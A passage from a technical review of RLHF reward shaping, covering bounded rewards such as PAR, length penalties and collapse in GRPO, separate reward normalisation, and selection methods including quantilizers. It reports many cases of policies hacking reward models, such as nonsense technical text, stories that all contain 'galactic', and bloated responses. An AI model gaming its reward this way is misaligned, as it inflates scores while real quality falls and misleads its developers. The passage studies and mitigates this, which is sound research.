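The main experiment used Gemma2-2B and UltraFeedback, a dataset of dialogue responses with preference labels. Fu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate the preferred responses, then trained a reward model on the preferences, and ran PPO for one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, judged the results on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares responses with those of the starting model and can correct for length, and MT-Bench grades two-turn conversations out of 10.

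Three of the rival methods change the reward model. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, ODIN trains a separate output to capture the effect of length, and a regularised reward model is trained with a penalty on large scores. The other four transform the score. Standardisation subtracts a running mean and divides by a running standard deviation. Running clipping limits the score to within one standard deviation of the running mean. Min-max scaling maps the range between the lowest and highest scores to the interval from 0 to 1. The fourth is the log-sigmoid of Wang and colleagues.

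| Treatment | Length-controlled win rate after one epoch | MT-Bench score | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
| Unshaped reward | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 1.36 | 3,672 |
| Regularised reward model | 0.0% | 1.45 | 1,868 |
| Standardisation | 0.03% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Running clipping | 0.0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
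| WARM | 60.7% | 4.73 | 1,073 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |

The methods that failed during the epoch did far worse than those that didn't. A win rate near zero means the judge preferred the untrained model almost every time. In one example, a user asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, and the policy trained with unshaped rewards answered with a meaningless string of technical and celestial words. PAR's lead over min-max scaling is much smaller, at 3.8 points with length control and 4.4 without it. Both are below the lead of at least 5 points that Fu and colleagues claim in one version of the abstract.

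The ranking also depends on when training stops. When Fu and colleagues took the checkpoint with the highest win rate on test prompts from each run, the unshaped reward reached 70.5%, almost the same as PAR at the end of the epoch. The seven alternatives to PAR scored between 69% and 72.2%, with the log-sigmoid highest. A developer who evaluated the policy every tenth of an epoch and stopped at the peak would have gained little from PAR. But finding the peak requires a measure of quality other than the reward model, because the proxy reward keeps rising after quality has begun to fall.

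The choice of when to stop training matters less with PAR. In a second epoch, its win rate stayed high while those of min-max scaling and WARM declined. Fu and colleagues describe the benefit as delaying hacking and widening the window for early stopping, which seems fair.

### A ceiling that moves with the policy

Running clipping failed as completely as no treatment, but a fixed ceiling made reward hacking much less severe when Fu and colleagues replaced every score above 5 with 5. They don't explain the difference, but the likely reason is that the running limit moves with the policy. Suppose scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the clip caps them at 2. Once the policy has learned to average 5, with the same standard deviation, the cap is 6. The clip removes outliers at every step, but it sets no fixed level above which higher scores stop increasing the reward.

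The training curves fit this interpretation. With the unshaped, standardised, clipped and log-sigmoid rewards, hacking appeared when the proxy reward reached about 6. With PAR and min-max scaling, the proxy reward never passed that level. The log-sigmoid also levels off, but at higher scores than PAR, because its reference is the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores instead of a typical score, and above that reference it is between one and two times as steep as a sigmoid with the same centre.

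The failure of standardisation suggests that a more stable critic doesn't fully explain PAR's success. Standardised rewards have a variance of about 1, so the critic's targets shouldn't reach the huge values that Fu and colleagues blame for its instability, yet the policy still ended up with a win rate of 0.03%. However, the target for a given response drifts as the running mean changes, which may cause other problems.

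Min-max scaling also relies on running statistics, and it worked for an epoch. This may be partly because shrinking the reward in PPO gives the KL penalty more relative weight. If scores have ranged from −10 to 10, min-max scaling divides them by 20, which makes the penalty 20 times as large relative to the reward. PAR has a similar effect, which grows as the score rises. Its slope is 0.25 at the reference score and about 0.1 two points above it, where a KL coefficient of 0.01 restrains the policy about as much as a coefficient of 0.1 would with raw scores.

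Fu and colleagues raised the KL penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 without reward shaping. This reduced reward hacking and led to about the same proxy reward as PAR. PAR still had the higher win rate, so a stronger KL penalty can't fully explain its advantage.

### With a critic and without one

The later tests used another dialogue dataset, HH-RLHF, and four base models. With unshaped rewards and PPO, Llama3.1-8B showed reward hacking from about step 1,600 to step 2,500, and then the proxy reward itself collapsed. PAR kept training steady. PAR made little difference on Qwen3-4B-Base, which didn't collapse even with unshaped rewards. Fu and colleagues suspect that earlier training in reasoning made this model less sensitive to the shape of the reward, but they don't test this.

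They also ran Advantage Actor–Critic (A2C), which trains a critic but lacks PPO's limit on the policy step, and GRPO, which has no critic. The table gives the final win rate where the paper states one.

| Base model | A2C, unshaped | A2C, PAR | GRPO, unshaped | GRPO, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Collapse, 40% | About 74% | Stable | Stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Collapse, 0% | No collapse, modest gain | Mild late hacking | Mild late hacking |
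| Llama3.1-8B | Stable | Stable | 52% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Stable, little gain | Stable, little gain | 84% | 81% |

The collapses in A2C look different from ordinary reward hacking. On Gemma2-2B, the proxy reward first rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell, as expected when a policy exploits the reward model. Then the proxy reward dropped to about 1.7. A policy that was still exploiting the reward model would have kept its high score, so the optimisation itself had broken down. None of the GRPO runs broke down this way, with or without PAR, which is the main evidence that bounding helps mostly through the critic.

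The comparison has confounds, though. On Llama3.1-8B, the policy's learning rate was ten times higher with GRPO than with PPO and twenty times higher than with A2C, which could explain why hacking appeared with GRPO and not with A2C. The comparison is closer on Gemma2-9B, where A2C and GRPO used the same share of the data and A2C's policy learning rate was only half of GRPO's. A2C still collapsed there without shaping, while GRPO showed only mild hacking towards the end. But A2C lacks GRPO's clipping, so the critic is not the only difference. A2C on Llama3.1-8B also had a critic and an unbounded reward but remained stable, so that combination doesn't always lead to collapse.

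It is also not fully clear how large rewards harm training. The PPO implementation rescales the advantages within each batch, so large rewards can't simply make every update larger. If the harm comes through the critic, its errors must distort the advantages of some tokens relative to others.

The critic also can't explain the results of the GRPO runs on Llama3.1-8B. With unshaped rewards, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% while the proxy reward kept climbing. PAR reduced this decline but didn't prevent it. DPO, which doesn't use a reward model during training, reached a win rate of about 74% on the same model.

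Fu and colleagues' results suggest why hacking continues under PAR. The preference probabilities implied by the reward model at first agreed with the win rates reported by DeepSeek-V3, but the relationship weakened above a probability of about 0.8, or a score 1.4 points above the reference. The sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope there, so PAR keeps rewarding improvements that the reward model can no longer measure well, though at a declining rate. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't explored upper bounds other than 1 or worked out how fast the reward should level off.

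### Tests by other groups

*GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used PAR as a baseline for its own method. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on HH-RLHF and had another language model grade the responses from 0 to 1. PAR raised the average grade from 0.835 to 0.849 for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 0.867 to 0.876 for the one with 4 billion.

This small independent result may not confirm that PAR works, because the reward model's scores may have been too close together for the sigmoid to make a difference. The average scores from Zhou and colleagues' reward model, ArmoRM, were between about 0.05 and 0.085. If the scores of single responses also differ by no more than 0.1, the sigmoid is a straight line to within 0.1% over that range, and GRPO's normalisation removes the effect of any straight-line transform. Unless Zhou and colleagues rescaled the scores first, PAR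 could hardly have changed the updates, and the gains may be variation between runs. The sigmoid's width suits scores in Bradley–Terry units, so a developer who uses another kind of reward model has to rescale its scores.

Their mathematics experiment gives an idea of how large such variation can be. Its rewards were 0 or 1. Any increasing transform of these rewards still leaves two values, which GRPO turns into the same advantages as before, so PAR can't have an effect. The reported averages still moved from 39.8 to 39.3 on the smaller model and from 54.8 to 55.0 on the larger one.

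Zhou and colleagues also corrupted some of the dialogue rewards by giving below-average rollouts the highest reward in their group and above-average rollouts the lowest. PAR finished slightly behind plain GRPO in proxy reward when 5% of rewards were corrupted, and slightly ahead when 10% were. A bounded transform is unlikely to help much here, because it preserves the corrupted order.

In document parsing, where a model converts page images into structured text, *DocPO* (2026) compares ways of reshaping a base reward that already lies between 0 and 1. A sigmoid centred on 0.8 led to a benchmark score of 91.1, against 90.5 for stretching the rewards above 0.8 and 88.3 for replacing rewards with ranks. The paper's own scheme reached 92.2. The sigmoid added no new bound, so any benefit came from where it was steepest, which was near the top of the scale. PAR instead flattens high scores, on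 the assumption that they are unreliable.

### Other bounded rewards

PAR is closely related to the percentile reward. If we replace the sigmoid in its formula with a step function that is 0 below the reference score and 1 at or above it, the average becomes the share of reference responses that score no higher than the rollout. This share estimates the quantile reward that Matrenok and colleagues use. It doesn't depend on the reward model's units, which would avoid the problem with ArmoRM, but every rollout that outscores all ten references gets the same reward of 1. PAR still distinguishes among such rollouts, which may help or hurt.

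*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) takes the reference from the data instead of the starting model. The reward is the estimated probability that a rollout beats a known good answer to the same prompt, so it levels off once the rollout is clearly better. The framework uses PPO, which makes it hard to decide what the critic should be given as input. The reward depends on the good answer, but the policy isn't given that answer while it writes. A critic that is given the answer has information the policy lacks, while a critic without it has to predict a reward that depends on something missing from its input. PAR's critic has a similar problem, since the reference scores come from responses that it isn't given.

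None of these rewards removes the incentive to exploit a scorer within its bounds. In instruction following, for example, a program can check constraints such as a word limit, so the reward is bounded by construction. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), training Qwen3-1.7B on such checks raised constraint satisfaction from 22.2 to 41.4, but response quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16. The policy also exploited an added bonus for responses to which a reference model assigned high probability. Its responses grew to more than three times their original length, and quality fell further, to 1.91.

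Limiting the bonus to a range of likelihoods kept quality at 4.01. Quality fell to 3.51 without the upper limit, so the bound did protect the bonus from reward hacking. However, constraint satisfaction improved much less with the bound, reaching only 28.8.

### Penalties for specific exploits

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the score unbounded and subtract penalties for particular behaviours. Every five training steps, a large language model examines a sample of rollouts for behaviours that the reward model seems to reward, and writes a description of at most one new behaviour. A smaller model then checks every rollout against the active descriptions, and each match lowers its score by 0.5 points. A penalty lapses when no sampled rollout triggers it any more.

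Their experiments also confirm that reward hacking can occur without a critic. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps with a variant of GRPO, which has no critic, that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With the raw Bradley–Terry score as the reward, the reward model's score kept rising, but quality peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 on a counselling benchmark and from 58.9 to 54.8 on a creative-writing benchmark. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

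With penalties, the final results were 3.80 and 60.5. The peaks also rose, to 3.92 and 62.1, whereas PAR did not raise the peak in the experiments of Fu and colleagues. Baldo and colleagues compared their method with the raw score, not a bounded one, so the size of its advantage over PAR is unknown. But the penalties add information from outside the score, so they can rank an exploit below an honest answer even when the reward model scored the exploit higher. They require two additional language models during training and can only cover exploits that those models recognise. Retraining the reward model on the discovered habits did not prevent hacking.

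## When do length penalties stabilise training, and when do they cause collapse?

Length is one of the easiest things to add to a reward because a program can count tokens exactly. Developers add it for two reasons. First, a correctness reward gives the same reward to a correct answer of 50 tokens as to one of 2,000, although the longer one takes far more compute to generate. Second, every training run has a maximum response length, and a response that reaches the limit stops before its final answer, so the verifier marks it wrong even if the reasoning was sound.

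Truncation can distort test results too. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers. Its limit of 4,352 tokens cut off 1.3 to 10.3% of the GRPO-trained models' responses on the main test. On unfamiliar kinds of problems, it cut off 20 to 55%, and the paper draws no conclusions from those results.

### Two treatments for truncated responses

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other. They dealt with truncation in two ways. Overlong filtering leaves truncated responses out of the loss, so they don't push the policy in any direction. Soft overlong punishment adds a penalty that grows as a response of length |y| approaches the limit:

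$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0, & |y|\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-|y|}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<|y|\le L_{\max}\\[4pt] -1, & |y|>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

L_max was 20,480 tokens and L_cache, the width of the penalty zone, was 4,096. Responses of up to 16,384 tokens therefore had no penalty, and a correct response of 18,432 tokens scored 0.5 instead of 1. A correct response of 20,480 tokens scored 0, which is better than the −1 for a wrong response with no length penalty.

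On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest with 30 problems, plain GRPO reached an average accuracy of 30%. Overlong filtering raised it to 36%. An unrelated change to PPO's clipping then raised it to 38%, and the soft penalty raised it to 41%. Each change was added to the previous ones, so these results don't show what each would do alone or in a different order.

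Later tests of the filtering gave different results, mostly depending on the length limit. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found substantial benefits with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but with a limit of 20,000, models trained with filtering wrote longer responses than those trained without it. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) raised the limit in stages. Filtering stabilised training while the limit was short, but in the last stage, at 32,000 tokens, the model trained without it was more concise and performed better, particularly on programming. This is probably because a short limit cuts off a lot of sound reasoning, while a response that fills 32,000 tokens has more often gone wrong and should be penalised.

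Filtering out truncated responses also removes the penalty for writing too much. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that masking these responses raised accuracy on the responses that finished, but the share of truncated responses kept growing and overall training accuracy kept falling. Its final recipe does not use masking. The six-point gain in *DAPO* may therefore depend on its model and settings, especially since its length limit was close to the one at which *Part I* found longer responses.

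### When length is the only difference left

Suppose a reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.01 points per 1,000 tokens. The penalty looks negligible. Four rollouts of 1,000 to 1,300 tokens then get these GRPO advantages:

| Length in tokens | Only the two longer answers correct | All correct | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.999 | +1.34 | +1.34 |
| 1,100 | −1.001 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
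| 1,200 | +1.001 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 1,300 | +0.999 | −1.34 | −1.34 |

In the mixed group, correctness determines almost all of the advantage, and 100 extra tokens change it by only 0.002. When all the answers are correct or all are wrong, the same 100 tokens change it by 0.89, about 450 times as much. Reducing the penalty's weight would not change the 0.89, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. In the all-correct group, the policy at least learns to answer briefly on problems it can solve. In the all-wrong group, the update makes a wrong answer more likely because it is short, so the policy learns to stop early on hard problems.

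How often this happens depends on how difficulty varies across prompts. If the policy has a 70% chance of success on every rollout, only 0.3% of groups of 16 are entirely right or entirely wrong. That rises to 44% on a prompt where the chance is 95% or 5%.

The soft penalty in *DAPO* avoids most of the problem because it is zero up to 16,384 tokens, so equally correct responses within that limit get the same reward whatever their length. But if 15 of 16 correct responses are within the limit and the other is one token over, that one gets an advantage of −3.87, the lowest possible in a group of 16. The complete method removes such cases by discarding groups that are all correct or all wrong.

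### Which penalties collapsed

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, compared length rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, for 1,200 steps of GRPO with groups of 16. Apart from a bonus for correct formatting, the rewards in their main comparison have the form

$$r=c+\alpha\,c\,f(\ell)-\beta\,(1-c)\,f(\ell),\qquad f(\ell)=1-\ell/L$$

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens and L is the limit of 8,192. The weight α sets a bonus for short correct answers, and β sets a length term for wrong ones. Lee and colleagues define collapse as very short reasoning together with accuracy at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. The table gives the results with α = 0.3 on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems on which the untrained model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens per response.

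| β | Final accuracy | Final length in tokens | Step at which the paper first marks collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 | None |
| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 | 600 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 | 800 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 | 1,000 |

Training with a simpler reward, which subtracted 0.3ℓ/L for every answer, right or wrong, ended at 68.0% and 561 tokens. Lee and colleagues report that, across all their tests, training collapsed in all eight that applied a continuous length term to wrong answers, and in one of the six that applied it only to correct answers or used a simple cutoff.

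They describe two ways training can collapse. In the first, a length penalty on wrong answers keeps shortening them, slightly in groups that mix right and wrong answers and sharply in groups where every answer is wrong. In the second, the bonus for short correct answers shortens the reasoning until the policy can no longer solve the problems. The second can happen even when β is 0.

The runs are weak evidence for the first route. As printed, the β term penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, so it should make wrong answers longer. Another of the collapsed rewards gave every wrong answer −1 regardless of length. In the table, collapse came later as β increased, as we would expect if the bonus for short correct answers was causing the shortening and the β term was counteracting it, but with only one run for each positive β, the order could be chance. The paper's proof that the advantages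 in all-wrong groups grow without limit is also mistaken, because no advantage can exceed 1 in a group of two or 3.87 in a group of 16.

The second route fits the results better. All five runs in the table had the bonus for short correct answers, and four collapsed. In an all-correct group, the bonus is the only source of differences in reward between rollouts, and it acts at full strength. Such groups become more common as accuracy rises, so the pressure to shorten answers can grow even if α stays the same.

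Lee and colleagues' remedy, the Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward (ACOER), gives a wrong answer no length term and a correct answer the reward

$$r=1+\alpha_t\,g(\ell/B_t),\qquad g(x)=\frac{\log(1+5(1-x))}{\log 6}$$

The budget B_t is 85% of a running average of correct answers' lengths, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The weight α_t starts at 0.02, rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and falls by 5% at a time when accuracy has dropped by two points or more. The printed formula doesn't define g for responses longer than 1.2 B_t, which is only 2% above the average correct length, so a working implementation has to cap g.

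The ACOER run didn't collapse. Its responses on MATH-500 were 2,134 tokens long, 62% shorter than the untrained model's, and its accuracy was 88.4%. On the hardest fifth of difficulty levels, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. GRPO with only a correctness reward still shortened responses by 26%, with an accuracy of 88.8%.

One stable run is weak evidence that ACOER prevents collapse, since one of the two runs with a fixed bonus was also stable. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt it, because α_t cancels in an all-correct group for the same reason the 0.01 did in the example, so lowering α_t reduces the pressure only in mixed groups.

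### A floor under short answers

A policy can also drift towards very short answers when its reward contains no length penalty. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user against the evidence. Their reward had five terms, most of them based on a model that estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. In the first version, the average response length fell below 60 tokens by step 400, and the KL divergence rose to 0.74.

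Mohsin and colleagues explain that short, evasive answers all received about the same low reward, so the advantages vanished and learning stopped. That may explain why the policy kept giving such answers, but not why it started. It may have started because one reward term favours responses that don't contradict what the model said without social pressure, and a vague sentence that contradicts nothing scores almost full marks on that term.

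In the next version, any response under 60 words received a reward of zero. Length and reward became stable, and the KL divergence stayed close to zero. It isn't clear how much the 60-word minimum contributed, because the paper elsewhere credits a higher KL penalty and supervised training beforehand. Leaving out the supervised training made all four of the paper's sycophancy measures worse.

A floor of zero can also fail in two ways. The five terms can add up to a negative number, and then a short answer scores better than a bad long one. If every rollout in a group is too short, they all score zero, and nothing pushes the policy back towards longer answers. A safer floor would be lower than the worst score a longer answer can get, and it has to be in place while the policy still writes some longer answers.

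### Adding a second reward of any kind

The same difficulties arise with any secondary term, such as a bonus for correct formatting or for code that runs without errors. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalising each reward separately within the group before combining them. With n rewards, rollout j gets

$$A_j=\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j}-\operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}$$

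and a second normalisation, across the whole batch, keeps the total from growing with the number of rewards. The weights w_k apply after the first normalisation, so it can't cancel them. In the example with four rollouts, giving the length term a weight of 0.01 at this point limits its contribution to 0.013 in all three groups, against 1 for correctness in the mixed group. The rescaling across the batch leaves this proportion unchanged.

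Liu and colleagues compared separate normalisation with GRPO on mathematics, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. With both methods, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model learned to meet the limit within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped and then recovered. With GRPO, correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses grew sharply, so a simple cutoff doesn't guarantee stability. The final AIME accuracy was 23.1% with GRPO and 29.4% with separate normalisation, compared with 29.8% before training.

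Changing the length reward's weight had surprisingly little effect. With a 7-billion-parameter model, halving it from 1 to 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by about a percentage point or less, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. Giving the length point only to correct answers worked better. A group of 16 shows why. Suppose seven rollouts are correct and within the limit, one is correct but too long, and eight are wrong and within the limit. With equal weights, and before any rescaling across the batch, the advantages are:

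| Rollout | Length point for all, rewards summed | Length point for all, normalised separately | Length point if correct, rewards summed | Length point if correct, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, within limit | +1.13 | +1.26 | +1.10 | +2.13 |
| Correct, too long | −0.88 | −2.87 | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| Wrong, within limit | −0.88 | −0.74 | −0.97 | −1.88 |

If every response can earn a point for acceptable length, a correct answer that is too long scores no higher than a wrong one that earns the point. Normalising the correctness and length rewards separately makes this worse, because the long answer is the only one to miss the length point. If only correct answers can earn that point, they always score higher than wrong ones, whether the rewards are normalised separately or together.

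In the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, this change raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with separate normalisation. Only the last figure is higher than the untrained model's 55.4%. The share of responses over the limit also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% with separate normalisation, but stayed below the 85.6% measured before training.

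Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation also stops GRPO from inflating a small secondary term. The term then keeps its intended size, but that may be too small for the model to learn from. Liu and colleagues tried this on a tool-calling task where the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, the trained models produced the correct format 0% of the time, against 76% with ordinary GRPO and 81% with separate normalisation. More generally, *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, notes that a component that varies a lot can dominate the sum even when the others have substantial weights.

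*BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, points out that separate normalisation can also distinguish responses that reach the same total in different ways. But separate normalisation stretches the differences in each reward to full scale in every group, even meaningless ones like those between the answers that scored from 7.0 to 7.3. A noisy secondary reward therefore needs either a small weight after normalisation or a step that turns its meaningless differences into ties.

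## Which rollouts should the update keep?

Reshaping changes how much a rollout's score counts but keeps every rollout in the update. A developer can also leave some rollouts out, usually by ranking those in a group by score and training only on certain positions, such as the top quarter, or the best and the worst. Whether this helps depends largely on how reliable the scores are at the two ends of the ranking, and the evidence on that is mixed.

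### Training on the best answers only

The simplest method is to sample several responses per prompt, keep the highest-scoring ones and fine-tune the model on them as if a person had written them. This is called rejection sampling or filtered fine-tuning, and it does not require computing advantages. RAFT, a 2023 method by Dong and colleagues, trains on the best response to each prompt.

Fine-tuning makes every kept response more likely, but GRPO can make some of them less likely because it compares them with each other. If we keep only the top two of the eight invented scores, 2.2 and 6.0, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, so the response scoring 2.2, which is the best real answer, becomes less likely. The risk-seeking policy gradient of Petersen and colleagues (2021) uses the cutoff score as the baseline, so no kept rollout can have a negative advantage. They used it to search for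 formulas that fit data, where only the best result matters.

In an early comparison on noisy rewards, filtering did worse than offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, on four million Reddit comments. Their method estimates the value of each possible next token and uses the estimates to steer the model's choices. A toxicity filter scored the model's comments at 0 if harmless, −5 if moderately toxic and −10 if toxic. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged −3.51, fine-tuning on harmless comments only averaged −0.74, and the new method averaged 0. When the reward was 10 for a comment with positive upvotes and 0 otherwise, the averages were 4.87, 7.06 and 9.83, in the same order.

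A likely reason is that filtering gives a poor comment full weight in the training set if readers happened to upvote it, whereas a value estimate averages over many similar comments. Filtering still beat a simpler form of offline reinforcement learning on real upvotes, by 7.06 to 6.23. The near-perfect scores are also somewhat suspect, because a classifier predicted the upvotes of the generated comments. The toxicity filter gave the upvote-trained agents exactly −5 on average, with no measurable spread. If all of an agent's comments are moderately toxic, it may have found something that the classifier overrates.

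### How much harm one round of selection can do

Training on the best few of a fixed model's responses has one attractive property, which is easy to prove. Suppose each response y does some harm h(y) that the score ignores, and that h is never negative. We sample N responses from the base model and keep m of them, a fraction q = m/N. The kept responses are among the N, so their total harm can't exceed the total harm of all N. Dividing by m and averaging over many samples gives

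$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1m\sum_{\text{kept}}h(y)\Big]\;\le\;\frac{N}{m}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[h(y)]\;=\;\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[h(y)]$$

If one in a thousand of the base model's responses is harmful, then at most one in a hundred of the highest-scoring tenth is harmful. The proof doesn't use the scores, so the bound holds however wrong the reward model is.

Jessica Taylor proposed an agent built on this idea, the quantilizer, in 2016. It ranks the actions of a trusted base distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market. An agent that maximises its profit might crash the market, because nothing in its goal counts against a crash. A quantilizer with ordinary traders' strategies as its base distribution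 is at most 1/q times as likely as those traders to cause a crash. A model fine-tuned on the top fraction q of a fixed model's samples imitates a quantilizer, with the fixed model as the base distribution.

The bound works because no response can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. This is stricter than a KL penalty. In the heavy-tailed example of Kwa and colleagues, the policy made extreme responses ten million times as likely with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make them at most ten times as likely.

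*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee fails if the score can leave out unlimited benefits as well as harms. The base model's responses may then look harmless on average only because large hidden benefits balance large hidden harms, and selection can keep the harms and discard the benefits. The guarantee also may not hold exactly in practice, because the fine-tuned model only approximates the responses it was trained on.

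The bound also no longer holds when selection is repeated on the updated policy. Each round can multiply a response's probability by up to 1/q, so after t rounds the limit is 1/qᵗ. Suppose an exploit gets the highest score and makes up 0.1% of the base model's responses. If each round trains the policy to match the top tenth of its current output exactly, the exploit's share rises to 1%, then 10%, then 100%. Reinforcement learning samples from an updated policy at every step, so the limit soon becomes too loose to be useful. To keep the original bound, the developer has to continue sampling from the original model.

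Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. One rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward when the true aim was to move forward and stay upright. In all three tasks, agents trained to maximise the flawed score did well on it and badly on the true aim; the robot leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers, which imitated the top-scoring human demonstrations, beat these agents every time. They clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations only on the robot task, with q = 0.01, and did slightly worse on the other two. Quantilization limits the harm from a bad score, but selecting by score helps only if the score is informative.

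### What wrong answers teach

Top-fraction training discards every failed rollout. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured what this loses in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per prompt and a reward of +1 or −1 from a verifier. One run used only the correct rollouts and another only the wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within 1 attempt and within 256.

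| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct rollouts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong rollouts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model that never saw a correct answer rewarded came within a point of GRPO on a single attempt. It also kept its ability to find rare solutions, which training on correct rollouts damaged. (A single problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME, so the differences there are less certain.)

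The gradient explains how this can work. A model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token and turns these numbers into probabilities. Let y be the token that the model sampled, with probability π_y, and v any other token. In a simple version of the objective, the update changes the logits in proportion to

$$\Delta z_y\propto R\,\pi_y(1-\pi_y),\qquad \Delta z_v\propto -R\,\pi_v\,\pi_y$$

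where R is +1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose the sampled token had probability 0.5 and two alternatives had 0.4 and 0.1. If the response was wrong, the changes are −0.25, +0.20 and +0.05, so the alternative that the model already favoured gains most. If the response was correct, the signs reverse and that same alternative loses most, even if it would also have led to a correct answer. Training on correct rollouts therefore narrows the policy, and the entropy measurements of Zhu and colleagues agree: entropy fell quickly in that run and stayed near its starting level in the run on wrong rollouts.

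Penalising errors can only shift probability towards outputs that are already likely, so the method needs a model whose likely outputs include good alternatives. Zhu and colleagues restrict their recommendation to models with strong prior knowledge, such as Qwen. They also used a verifier, so a rollout with a low reward was nearly always wrong. A reward model may give a correct answer a low score just because it is badly written.

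Which failures the update keeps may also matter. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses give a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers. A rule that keeps only the lowest-scoring rollout will often select an obvious failure over a near miss.

### Keeping the best and the worst

Zhang and colleagues based their method, PF-PPO, on the finding that their reward model was more reliable at high and low scores than in between. They grouped responses with similar scores, computed the share of correct programs in each group and repeated this ten times. The share was more consistent at high and low scores than in the middle. They found the same pattern on two more programming benchmarks and two mathematics benchmarks.

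Part of this pattern would appear with any scorer. If half of the programs in a group of 100 are correct, the share varies by about 5 percentage points by chance between samples. If 95% are correct, it varies by about 2. The pattern also describes averages, so even if a group of top-scoring programs is 90% correct every time, training on it still reinforces the incorrect tenth.

PF-PPO ranks N responses to a prompt from best to worst and draws the ones to train on with fixed probabilities. Zhang and colleagues compare three sets of probabilities:

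$$\begin{aligned}\text{best-of-}N:&\quad(1,\,0,\,\dots,\,0)\\ \text{best-random}:&\quad\Big(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{1}{2(N-1)},\ \dots,\ \tfrac{1}{2(N-1)}\Big)\\ \text{best-worst}:&\quad\Big(\tfrac12,\,0,\,\dots,\,0,\,\tfrac12\Big)\end{aligned}$$

The update used an average of two of the five responses sampled per prompt, so the policy and the critic had less than half as many responses to process.

To choose among the rules before training, they averaged the reward model's scores and true correctness over groups with similar scores. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in average correctness that a linear fit to the average scores explains. The table gives R² for the starting policy and the percentage of problems that each trained 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved at the first attempt.

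| Rule | R² | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
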